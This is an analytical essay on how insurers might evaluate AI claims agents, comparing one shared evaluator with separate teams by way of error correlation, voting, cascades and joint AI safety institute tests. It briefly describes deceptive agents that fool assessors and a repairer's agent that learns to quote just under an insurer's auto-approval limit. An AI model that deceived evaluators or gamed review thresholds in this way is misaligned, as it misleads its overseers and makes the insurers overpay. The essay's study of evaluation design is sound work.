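Sometimes harm is proportional to the number of deployments. If the agent overpays claims, each insurer bears its own losses, and ten insurers lose ten times as much as one. For a given error rate, the expected loss is then the same under both arrangements, so the insurers can choose between them on cost and accuracy. This usually favours a single evaluator, which can spend ten teams' test budgets on one larger test.

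A single deployment may also be enough to cause all the harm. Suppose the ten insurers share a database of suspected fraudsters, and an unsafe agent at any one of them would leak it. The chance of a leak is 10% with a single evaluator and 65% with separate teams.

Some failures do more harm when they happen together. If one insurer's agent wrongly refuses claims after a flood, an ombudsman has time to help the policyholders who complain. If all ten agents do so in the same week, the ombudsman can't keep up, and no insurer has spare staff to lend. If harm grows with the square of the number of insurers affected, the expected harm is 10 units with a single evaluator and 1.9 with separate teams.

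The table shows that separate teams are still riskier if two simultaneous failures are enough to cause the harm (26% against 10%), but slightly safer if it takes three (7% against 10%). Their advantage grows quickly beyond three. Insurers therefore need to ask how many simultaneous failures their customers and regulators could withstand.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) addresses the general problem behind the case where one deployment is enough. It considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the group, and each judges the step's value with some random error but no bias. The group still acts too often, because the member with the most optimistic estimate can act alone. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who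 brought rabbits to Australia in 1859, when many others could have done so. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Their formula is the same as the one above, except that the error rate depends on how bad the step is. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value of the step is −1, each member has a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one member acts is about 50% with four members and 82% with ten. The insurers' false acceptance rate of 10% corresponds to an agent 1.28 standard deviations below the acceptable level. Separate teams would much more often pass an agent that is only slightly below that level, but such an agent would also do less harm.

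Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share their evidence, hold a vote, or demand a better result before acting alone. In one version of the model, in which the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for acting is 0.54 for a group of two and 1 for a group of four. Raising the threshold works without any communication, but the members have to know roughly how many others could act.

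Another remedy is to let one member decide for everyone. In the model, it hardly matters which member decides, and even a rule that picks the tallest removes the group's bias towards acting. A single evaluator would therefore protect the shared fraud database from this bias even if it were no more accurate than any insurer's own team. But the rule does not correct the deciding member's own mistakes and biases.

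The model fits the insurers less well for false rejections. Bostrom and colleagues assume that it matters only whether somebody acts, so if a few members are too cautious, someone else will take a worthwhile step and everyone benefits. An insurer that refuses a safe claims agent gets no benefit from a competitor's use of it. A stricter threshold therefore harms the insurers more than it harms the group in the model.

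The curse can also work in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic member can block it and the group acts too rarely. Suppose the agent could settle claims between insurers only if all ten used it. A single evaluator would approve a safe agent for all ten 80% of the time, but ten separate teams would all approve it only 11% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice, because much of what people now see as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because people were otherwise too deferential. Whether acting alone would help the insurers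 depends on whether their teams are already too cautious. A team may well be too cautious if its managers blame it for every failure but never for a missed opportunity.

### Two firms or two bureaus

The economists Sah and Stiglitz asked how the way decisions are organised changes the effect of individual errors in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared two systems, each with two decision-makers. In a "polyarchy", two firms judge projects independently, and a project that one firm rejects goes to the other. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau passes the projects it approves to a higher bureau, which must also approve them before they go ahead.

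If each decision-maker approves a given project with probability p, and their judgments are independent, the project goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) in the polyarchy and p² in the hierarchy. The polyarchy therefore accepts more projects of every kind. With the insurers' error rates, the two systems compare with a single decision-maker as follows:

| | Single decision-maker | Polyarchy: either may approve | Hierarchy: both must approve |
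|---|---|---|---|
| Safe agent approved | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| Unsafe agent approved | 10% | 19% | 1% |

The systems differ only when the two decision-makers disagree, because the polyarchy accepts those projects and the hierarchy rejects them. If a share α of projects is good, each good project gains z₁ and each bad one loses z₂, the polyarchy's advantage in expected profit is

2 × [α z₁ p₁(1 − p₁) − (1 − α) z₂ p₂(1 − p₂)]

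where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that one decision-maker approves a good and a bad project. With the insurers' figures, p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.16 and p₂(1 − p₂) is 0.09. If half the agents on offer are safe, the hierarchy is better when an unsafe agent costs more than about 1.8 times what a safe one gains. If only one in five is safe, the hierarchy is better unless a safe agent gains at least 2.25 times what an unsafe one costs.

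The hierarchy resembles an arrangement in which each insurer deploys an agent only if both the shared evaluator and its own team approve it. The chance that at least one of the ten insurers deploys an unsafe agent is then 6.5%, lower than with the shared evaluator alone or separate teams alone. However, each insurer deploys a safe agent only 64% of the time, and the evaluator still wrongly rejects one safe agent in five, which prevents all ten insurers from deploying it.

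These figures assume that the evaluator's approval doesn't make the local team less careful. Sah and Stiglitz give a reason to doubt this. When decision-makers choose their own standards, firms in a polyarchy are stricter than bureaus in a hierarchy. Nobody rechecks a firm's decision, and the firm knows that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees. Bureaus can be more lenient because they rely on each other. A local team could reasonably lower its pass mark for an agent that has already passed a good evaluation, but if it does, the 1% false acceptance rate no longer holds.

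With fixed standards, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. Letting the decision-makers choose their standards can reverse this. In an example where both systems adjusted their standards and good and bad projects had equal stakes, Sah and Stiglitz found that the polyarchy earned more if fewer than half the projects were good. They treat this as a single case that depends on a particular distribution of errors.

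Their polyarchy also differs from ten separate insurers because once one firm accepts a project, the other can no longer take it, so the same bad project never does damage twice. The model shows how errors change whether anyone accepts a project, but it doesn't cover the case where all ten insurers deploy the same unsafe agent.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) address that risk more directly in a later paper, *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*. They find that the quality of appointed managers varies more over time in a centralised system, because one very good or very bad decision-maker affects more appointments. A shared evaluator has the same effect on the quality of deployed agents, because its good and bad judgements affect all ten insurers.

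### Correlated errors

The 65% figure depends on the ten teams making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half the time all ten share one verdict, perhaps because they rely on the same benchmark, and the rest of the time they judge independently. The chance that at least one insurer deploys an unsafe agent is then

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 65% = 38%

The average number of deployments stays at one however often the teams share a verdict, but the other figures change:

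| How often the teams share one verdict | Unsafe agent deployed by at least one insurer | Unsafe agent deployed by all ten | Safe agent refused by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 65% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 25% of the time | 51% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 5% | 10% |
| 75% | 24% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Always | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Correlation therefore helps if one deployment is enough to cause the harm, and hurts if the worst outcome is a failure at all ten. If the teams always reach the same verdict, nine of the ten assessments the insurers pay for add no information.

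The way assessors' errors coincide also affects what is deployed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a model from reliability engineering to auditors of AI agents. Its "beta factor" is the share of an auditor's misses that come from a cause shared with the other auditors, such as using the same model family or set of tools. In the model, a shared cause makes all the auditors miss a fault, but never makes them all catch one.

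Suppose half of each team's false acceptances come from a cause that affects all ten teams. All ten then pass an unsafe agent together 5% of the time, as they do when they share a verdict half the time. In the remaining cases, each team independently accepts the unsafe agent about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall false acceptance rate at 10%. The chance that at least one insurer deploys the agent is 45%, compared with 38% when the teams share a verdict half the time. Adding more teams of the same kind cannot reduce the 5% chance that all of them miss the problem.

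Teams can also make the same mistakes without sharing anything. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

Some unsafe agents may likewise be harder to detect than others. Suppose half of them are obvious, and each team passes these 1% of the time, while the other half are deceptive, and each team passes these 19% of the time. Each team still passes 10% of unsafe agents on average, and the teams still judge independently. But the chance that at least one insurer deploys an unsafe agent is under 10% for an obvious agent and 88% for a deceptive one, so the overall chance is now 49%. All ten insurers would still almost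 never deploy the same unsafe agent. The insurers could not see this pattern from a single correlation figure, so they also need to know which agents their teams get wrong together.

### How much assessors' errors overlap

The evidence suggests that AI judges' errors overlap substantially. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the second, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A deployer that switches to a more accurate judge may therefore lose some independence from other deployers' judges.

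Models' errors can overlap even more on professional questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and attributes this to shared misconceptions, often because one wrong option looks attractive. If ten insurers each use a judge model to interpret policy wordings, an ambiguous exclusion clause could mislead all ten judges in the same way.

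Researchers sometimes express overlap as an effective number of independent assessors:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of assessors and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Ten teams with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent teams by this measure, and no number of such teams is worth more than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this approach to nine judge models from seven families, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.33 to 0.44. If the insurers' teams shared verdicts that often, the chance of at least one deploying an unsafe agent would be between 41% and 47%.

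These studies probably overstate the overlap between separate teams, because all the models judged the same material, and the *AgentStripes* panels agreed much less when they saw different files. The studies also tested only models, so they provide little evidence about teams in which people make the decisions. And agreeing on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question differs from jointly approving an unsafe agent.

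The insurers can measure how much their teams' errors overlap with the proficiency test of 100 recorded claims and 30 planted errors, if they record which errors each team misses as well as how many. If ten teams each miss 10% of the errors independently, there is only about a 5% chance that five or more teams will miss the same error. Even one error missed by that many teams would therefore suggest that the teams share a blind spot or that the error is unusually hard to spot. The test measures mistakes about single claims, so it gives only indirect evidence about verdicts on whole agents.

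### Choosing the best of ten agents

So far the assessors have judged one agent at a time. An insurer may instead have ten agents to choose from and want the best. Suppose the agents' true quality is normally distributed and an assessor's score equals the true quality plus a normally distributed error. If the insurer picks the agent with the highest score, its expected true quality is

1.54 × √reliability

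in standard deviations above the average agent. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between agents.

The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If assessments were perfectly reliable, the insurer's chosen agent would have an expected true quality that far above the mean. With less reliable assessments, part of the winner's lead comes from luck, and the expected true quality falls to 1.38 at a reliability of 0.8 and 1.09 at 0.5. The insurer still does much better than by choosing at random, which would on average give it an average agent.

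The winner's score overstates its quality because the highest score tends to go to an agent that is both good and lucky. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same effect in auctions, called the winner's curse, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much. The agent's score is overstated even if the test is unbiased. The errors average out to zero across all ten agents, but the insurer favours positive errors by picking the highest score.

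For example, suppose the ten claims agents are on average 96% accurate, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point:

| | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random test claims needed per agent | About 380 | About 1,540 |
| Winner's expected score | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Winner's expected true accuracy | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Overstatement | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |

With the less reliable test, the winning agent is worse but gets a higher score, which would also seem to meet the insurers' requirement of 98% accuracy. At a reliability of 0.5, the winner scores at least 98% in about 56% of such contests, but its true accuracy is that high in only about 13%. An insurer that uses the same test to choose an agent and to approve it will often deploy one that is less than 98% accurate.

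The insurer can correct the estimate by multiplying the winner's lead over the average by the reliability and adding the result to the average. If the winner scores 98.2%, the average is 96% and the reliability is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 97.1%. The correction works only if the insurer knows the reliability and the ten agents are typical of the field. Retesting the winner on new claims does not depend on either condition, because luck on the first test does not carry over. But a retest does not correct poor validity if the new claims are unrepresentative in the same way as the old ones.

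For a given reliability, the expected quality of the chosen agent is the same under both arrangements, but the spread again differs. At a reliability of 0.5, the chosen agent has a 1 in 11 chance of being worse than the average agent. If a single evaluator chooses such an agent, all ten insurers deploy it. Separate teams each run the same risk, but they will often choose different agents. At a reliability of 0.8, the chance falls to about 2%, so a shared choice is less risky if the evaluator is good.

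### Candidates who can take only one job

A well-known theoretical result seems to count against shared evaluators even when they are more accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

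They prove that under two conditions there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms would choose to use, even though they would hire better people in total if neither used it. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that the firm hiring second does better if its competitor has a less accurate ranking, because the competitor is then less likely to take the best person.

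The loss comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the candidate the algorithm ranks second. If it has its own ranking, it can often hire its own first choice, because the other firm has probably taken someone else. When both firms use a slightly more accurate algorithm, the first hire improves a little, but the second firm no longer has an independent ranking. Each firm still prefers the algorithm, because it would be at a disadvantage if it used the human evaluator while the other firm used the algorithm.

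The loss can be small or absent. In one example with three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan find that total hiring quality is about 4% lower. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another a firm can do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the human evaluators, the firms gain overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later analysis of a related hiring market, puts a limit on the loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It does not settle the question for other models.

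The result doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because a developer can sell copies of the same agent to everyone. If one insurer deploys the best claims agent, the other nine can deploy it too, so a more accurate shared ranking raises the expected quality for all ten. With a shared evaluator whose reliability is 0.8, each insurer can expect an agent 1.38 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.09 if the insurers use their own teams, whose reliability is 0.5.

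Some of the argument still applies, because an insurer may want a second agent from a different developer as a backup. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a similar choice, in which a committee that has made one hire can either take the next person on its list or meet again and make a new ranking. Under their first condition, the new ranking is better on average. An insurer could likewise choose its main agent from the shared ranking and its backup from an independent assessment. Scarcity can also return if a developer has enough staff to install its agent at only three insurers this year, or if one insurer buys exclusive rights.

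Kleinberg and Raghavan also warn that decision-makers who rely on the same evaluation miss good candidates, or "hidden gems". With agents, the loss could last longer than in a single round of hiring, because an agent that all ten insurers refuse produces no evidence from real use that could show they were wrong.

Kim and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, although they studied AI models that select people. They had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of their applicants. Even with 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is due to error.

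In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job. Kim and colleagues compared the results with their own ratings of a subset of the résumés. Firms using language models did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models had more errors in common than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. The ten insurers might also do better with several good assessments whose errors partly overlap than with ten weak ones, but the result comes from a small set of résumés and a simulation in which firms competed for applicants.

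Applicants, by contrast, did better on average when all the firms used one model. Those whom the model rated highly got several offers and could choose the job they preferred. Developers of agents benefit even more, because they can accept every offer. A developer whose agent passes a shared assessment gains ten customers at once, so it has more reason to tailor the agent to that assessment than to any one insurer's test. Such tailoring could raise the evaluator's false acceptance rate above the 10% assumed here, even if the evaluator's methods don't change.

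## Combining the judgments of separate teams

Insurers that assess agents separately can share their work and still make their own decisions. Sharing reduces the amount of testing needed and the effect of one team's bad luck, but some kinds of sharing also make the teams more likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

### What teams can share

| Shared item | What sharing reduces | Cost to independence | Cost to confidentiality |
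|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Disagreement over what counts as a wrong decision | Every team overlooks whatever the criteria omit | Low |
| Test cases | The work of writing and labelling cases | A faulty case misleads every team | Cases can contain customers' data, and a leak lets developers train on them |
| Raw results | Luck in which claims a team happened to test | Low, if teams judge their own results first | Logs can reveal customers' data and fraud checks |
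| Reported failures | The chance of missing a known weakness | Teams may search only for failures already reported | Reports can help attackers and embarrass the insurer |
| Verdicts | The effort of deciding | High, because a team can copy a verdict without testing anything | Verdicts reveal buying plans |

Shared criteria make the other items comparable. Hsu and colleagues want institutions with similar agents to describe them in the same vocabulary. Their scheme also separates results from common reference conditions from those in a deployer's own environment. Deployers could pool tests of individual capabilities, but each combination of capabilities would still need its own record, because capabilities can fail differently when they work together.

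Pooling raw results saves the most time. The 1,275-claim test needed to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one takes a single insurer more than 210 hours of handlers' time. If ten insurers each test 128 claims and pool the results, each spends about 21 hours. This works only if they all test the same version of the agent on similar claims. An insurer that finds eight errors in its own 128 claims should investigate them even if the pooled result is good, since an agent with a 1% error rate would be expected to make only one or two.

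The insurers could do this without exchanging whole files, by sharing each claim's type, the agent's decision and the correct decision. Better technical methods may follow. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

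A reported failure is useful because other teams can check it themselves. If one insurer describes how a forged invoice deceived the agent, the other nine can try a similar invoice the same day. A verdict is much less informative, since "approved" could mean that the agent passed easily or that it barely passed a test of 30 claims. Competing insurers that agree to refuse a supplier may also breach competition law, which is another reason to share evidence and decide separately.

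### Averaging scores

Averaging several teams' scores usually gives a more reliable result than using one team's. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for the improvement in 1910:

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of one assessor's scores, k is the number of assessors and R is the reliability of their average. Four assessors with an individual reliability of 0.5 reach

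4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8

When each assessor's scores have a reliability of 0.5, error causes as much of the variance in scores as real differences between agents do. Averaging the scores of four assessors leaves the real differences unchanged but cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the reliability to 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. Further gains come more slowly, and reaching 0.9 takes nine assessors.

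The formula assumes that the assessors are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If any two assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four scores has a reliability of only 0.62, and adding more assessors cannot raise it above 0.67.

Insurers could easily overlook this problem because shared errors look like agreement. In the same example, any two teams' scores would have a correlation of 0.75. An insurer that took this as each team's reliability and put it into the formula would get 0.92 for the average of four teams, when the correct figure is 0.62. Planted errors would help insurers tell shared errors from real agreement.

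Averaging also reduces only the errors that differ between teams. If four teams score recordings of the same 50 claims, averaging removes much of the variation in their strictness, but the result still depends on which 50 claims the agent happened to receive. If the agent really performs better at some insurers than at others, the average describes a typical insurer and may mislead an unusual one.

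### Voting on approval

Teams that reach only a yes or no can vote. Suppose five teams each pass an unsafe agent with probability 0.25, and their judgments are independent. The chance that at least three pass it is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.10

A majority vote of five fairly weak teams therefore has the same false acceptance rate as one evaluator with a rate of 0.10. If the five teams share one verdict half the time, the rate rises to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10, or about 0.18.

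Other voting rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Requiring unanimous approval lets any team veto the agent. The opposite rule approves the agent unless every team rejects it. The table compares the rules, assuming each team also rejects a safe agent with probability 0.20.

| Rule | False acceptance, independent teams | False rejection, independent teams | False acceptance, verdict shared half the time | False rejection, verdict shared half the time |
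|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team decides | 25% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Majority of five | 10% | 6% | 18% | 13% |
| All five must approve (any team can veto) | 0.1% | 67% | 13% | 44% |
| One approval is enough | 76% | 0.03% | 51% | 10% |

With these figures, only a majority vote lowers both errors. The veto almost eliminates false acceptances when the teams are independent, but it also blocks two-thirds of safe agents. If the teams often share a verdict, the veto still blocks 44% of safe agents. It also lets through 13% of unsafe ones, only 5 percentage points fewer than a majority vote.

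A majority vote helps only if each team is right more than half the time. If a deceptive agent fools each team 60% of the time, a majority vote of five teams would pass it 68% of the time, so the insurers would do better to rely on one team.

The insurers could reduce mistaken vetoes by requiring evidence. A team might be allowed to block the agent only if it demonstrated a serious failure, such as a payment to a stranger, that a second team could reproduce. A team that was too strict, or that had set up the agent wrongly, would then usually fail to block it. The rule would still miss failures that are rare or hard to reproduce, so each insurer should remain free to refuse the agent for itself.

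A binding vote also brings back the main risk of a single evaluator, since one wrong result affects all the insurers. They can limit this risk by treating the vote as advice.

### Insurers that decide in turn

An insurer often knows which agents its competitors have already approved. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how people who decide in turn can reasonably ignore their own evidence and follow those before them. This is called an informational cascade.

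Suppose half of all agents are safe, each insurer's test is right 75% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly. Each insurer sees the earlier decisions but not the test results behind them. The first insurer follows its own test, so it approves an unsafe agent 25% of the time. If it approves the agent and the second insurer's test is unfavourable, the second has one piece of evidence each way and can decide by coin toss. If both approve, the third should approve whatever its own test shows, because two approvals outweigh one unfavourable test. The fourth should do the same, because the third's approval didn't depend on its test and so adds no evidence. The tenth insurer may see nine approvals that are based on only two tests.

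The first two insurers have a 16% chance of starting such a run of approvals for an unsafe agent. If those two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third insurer decides as if it were the first. Counting these later starts, an unsafe agent has about a 19% chance of getting such a run. A late insurer that joins the run is wrong slightly less often than if it trusted its own test, which is wrong 25% of the time. But if all ten recorded their test results before seeing anyone else's and then followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

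The two arrangements use the same ten tests, but in a cascade most of the results never reach the other insurers. Each team should therefore record its score, evidence and verdict before it sees anyone else's. It can revise them afterwards, as long as the group keeps both versions. This delays the first insurer, which has to wait for the others before it can benefit from their results.

Real insurers differ from the model in ways that could make cascades weaker or stronger. If they fear wrong approvals more than wrong refusals, approvals will spread less easily and refusals more easily. They also tend to hear about approvals but not refusals. An insurer that knows of three approvals can't tell whether three insurers assessed the agent or thirty. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. One well-documented failure might make the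 insurers reconsider a long run of approvals.

### The 2025 joint testing exercise

Government institutes have tried joint testing. A ten-member international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot in November 2024 and a second exercise in February 2025. A third, published in July 2025, focused on agents. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK took part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise by the network. The network has since completed its first best-practice guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

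*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which Singapore led one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes standardised the 156 tasks, the simulated tools, the two agent models, the two judge models and the definitions of a pass. Singapore ran the main tests in English and eight other languages, and the institutes rated the recorded runs. After feedback from the previous exercise, the judge models' verdicts were kept on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human raters.

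Pass rates for safe behaviour ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages for one agent and from 14% to 35% for the other. It is hard to tell how much of this variation came from the agents, because some translations broke the tools and the institutes ran each combination of agent and language only once. Each institute rated between one and three languages, and some raters gave a pass or fail where others marked a run as impossible to assess. A strict institute could therefore make an agent look less safe in the languages it rated.

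Depending on the language, people disagreed with one judge model on 15% to 36% of runs and with the other on 23% to 41%. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed it for complying in part, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished the task. The institutes also found borderline tasks, such as sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to judge such cases before testing begins.

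The other part of the exercise covered cybersecurity. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models with the same starting settings and then divided up the variations. Some of the tasks they shared had faults. The instructions for one named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If ten insurers tested an agent on the same claim and it had a fault like this, they would all mark the agent down and might take their agreement as confirmation.

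The exercise was closer to a shared evaluator with many raters than to separate assessment. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in all three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but the leading institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. The published records do not show whether Kenya chose this role. A small insurer would be in a similar position if it contributed claims to a joint test but could not run the agent. It would be unable to check the result or repeat the test after an update.

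### Two institutes, two test systems

A later test by Singapore and South Korea gives better evidence about separate teams. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks that involved sensitive data. Each country's institute designed six of the tasks. Both used the same scoring criteria, judge model and three agent models, but each built its own test software. They ran each agent model ten times on each task. The table shows the share of runs that were completely correct and completely safe.

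| Agent model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The figures only partly support Baek and colleagues' conclusion that results are hard to reproduce with independently built systems. In five of the six comparisons, the two institutes' scores were within 5 points of each other, and on each set of tasks they ranked the models in the same order. The exception was Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap was 23 points. Its safety was almost the same in both systems, but it completed far fewer tasks correctly in Korea's. Ranked by correct completion alone, it fell from first place in Singapore's system to last in Korea's.

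An insurer choosing the best of the three models would have picked B from either institute's results. But an insurer that required a success rate of at least 50% on Singapore's tasks would have approved B based on Singapore's results and rejected it based on Korea's.

Some of the remaining differences came from how the institutes counted runs. Singapore excluded 17 runs of Korea's tasks that reached its time or step limits. If those runs counted as failures, the two institutes' results on Korea's tasks would differ by less than 2 points for every model. Insurers that plan to pool results should therefore agree in advance on how to treat unfinished runs.

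The institutes also found the same weakness in models A and C. In one task, a pushy customer asked the agent for a supplier's identity and prices, which it was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's system, Model A met 43% of the safety criteria and Model C met 47%. In Korea's, they met 58% and 57%. Model B met all of the criteria in both. Despite the different scores, either institute could have warned the other about models A and C.

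People checked a tenth of the runs, and their judgments matched the judge model's on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. The criteria covered specific facts, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". In Singapore's sample, the judgments matched on 92% of whole runs, more than in the 2025 exercise. More specific criteria probably helped, but the tasks and judge models also differed.

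This test probably overstates how closely ten insurers would agree if they worked alone. The two institutes planned the test together, and their shared judge model could have made the same mistakes in both sets of results.

### Agents that meet other organisations' agents

An insurer and a repair company also need to test their agents together, because sharing results can't reveal failures that arise only when the agents interact. According to Reid and colleagues, what the companies can control depends on where the agents meet. If several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules, none of them controls the whole environment, and their conflicting interests can cause new failures. On the open internet, agents may meet unfamiliar agents under no common authority, and some failures may appear only when very many agents interact.

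A platform used by insurers and repairers would be a shared environment of this kind. Suppose an insurer's claims agent pays repair bills below £2,000 without human review, and a repairer's agent records which quotes succeed. The repairer's agent might begin to quote £1,990 for most jobs. Both agents would have passed their own companies' tests, and neither would have broken a rule, but the insurer would overpay. The companies could look for such patterns by letting the agents negotiate hundreds of invented claims on a copy of the platform.

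They would first have to agree on the versions, the rules and what each agent may do for the other. Hsu and colleagues would put much of this in an agent's record, including how the agents are connected and who may delegate what. Confidentiality is harder here than between insurers, because the tester has to know the £2,000 limit to notice a repairer's agent exploiting it, but the repairer must not learn the limit. The insurer could use an invented limit for the test, or a neutral host could keep each side's settings secret.

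The number of combinations can also grow quickly. Ten insurers and 20 repairers make 200 pairs. If all the insurers use the same claims agent and the repairers use only three products, three joint tests could cover the standard configurations. Each pair could then run a smaller check with its own settings. On the open internet, an insurer can't list the agents that its own will meet. It can test against a range of simulated agents, but it should also use software to limit what its agent can agree to with any other agent.

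## Setting up a single evaluator

If the ten insurers decide to rely on one evaluator, someone must appoint it, pay it, give it access and check its work. The insurers also need to know what it will publish and how anyone can contest its verdict. The best evidence on these choices comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. For AI, there are mostly proposals, laws whose main duties have yet to begin, and a commercial certificate for agents.

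### Who appoints the evaluator

The insurers could appoint an evaluator themselves, perhaps through their trade association. They know the work and bear the losses if the evaluator approves a bad agent. But an association dominated by two large insurers may pick an evaluator that suits those two, and members eager to cut costs may press the evaluator for quick approvals.

A government agency is less exposed to that pressure, and the law can oblige developers to cooperate with it. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts, funding limits and public-sector salary caps can weaken such an agency, and point out that a nonprofit can do the job. ABET, a nonprofit, accredits US engineering degrees using expert reviewers, published criteria and formal appeals. They think the body that appoints evaluators should not also carry out evaluations, because it would then be judging its own work.

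A private company can also write a standard and accredit assessors itself. This is probably the quickest route, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the standard is good enough.

The appointing body also sets the scope of the evaluator's work. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, gives an example of what can go wrong. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers did. The insurers could make a similar mistake if they commissioned an audit only of claims that the agent refuses by itself. The audit would then miss an agent that recommends refusals to handlers who always agree.

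### One evaluator or several to choose from

A system that relies on a single verdict for each agent can still have several evaluators. An authority could license them, let each agent's developer pick one, and have all ten insurers accept the result. Competition may lower fees, shorten waiting times and give evaluators a reason to improve their methods. With only one evaluator, a developer that is wrongly refused has nowhere else to go.

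Competition between evaluators rewards leniency because their customers are developers, who want approval. Suppose three licensed evaluators pass 5%, 10% and 25% of unsafe agents. The average is about 13%, but if every developer goes to the most lenient evaluator, the insurers face a false acceptance rate of 25%. The stricter evaluators lose business until they relax their standards or close.

A developer can also try one evaluator after another until one passes its agent, and show the insurers only that verdict. In the table, each evaluator passes 10% of unsafe agents and 80% of safe ones, as before, and the evaluators' errors are assumed to be independent.

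| Evaluators the developer is willing to try | Unsafe agent gets a pass | Safe agent gets a pass | Unsafe share of approved agents, if half of all candidates are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| 3 | 27% | 99% | 21% |
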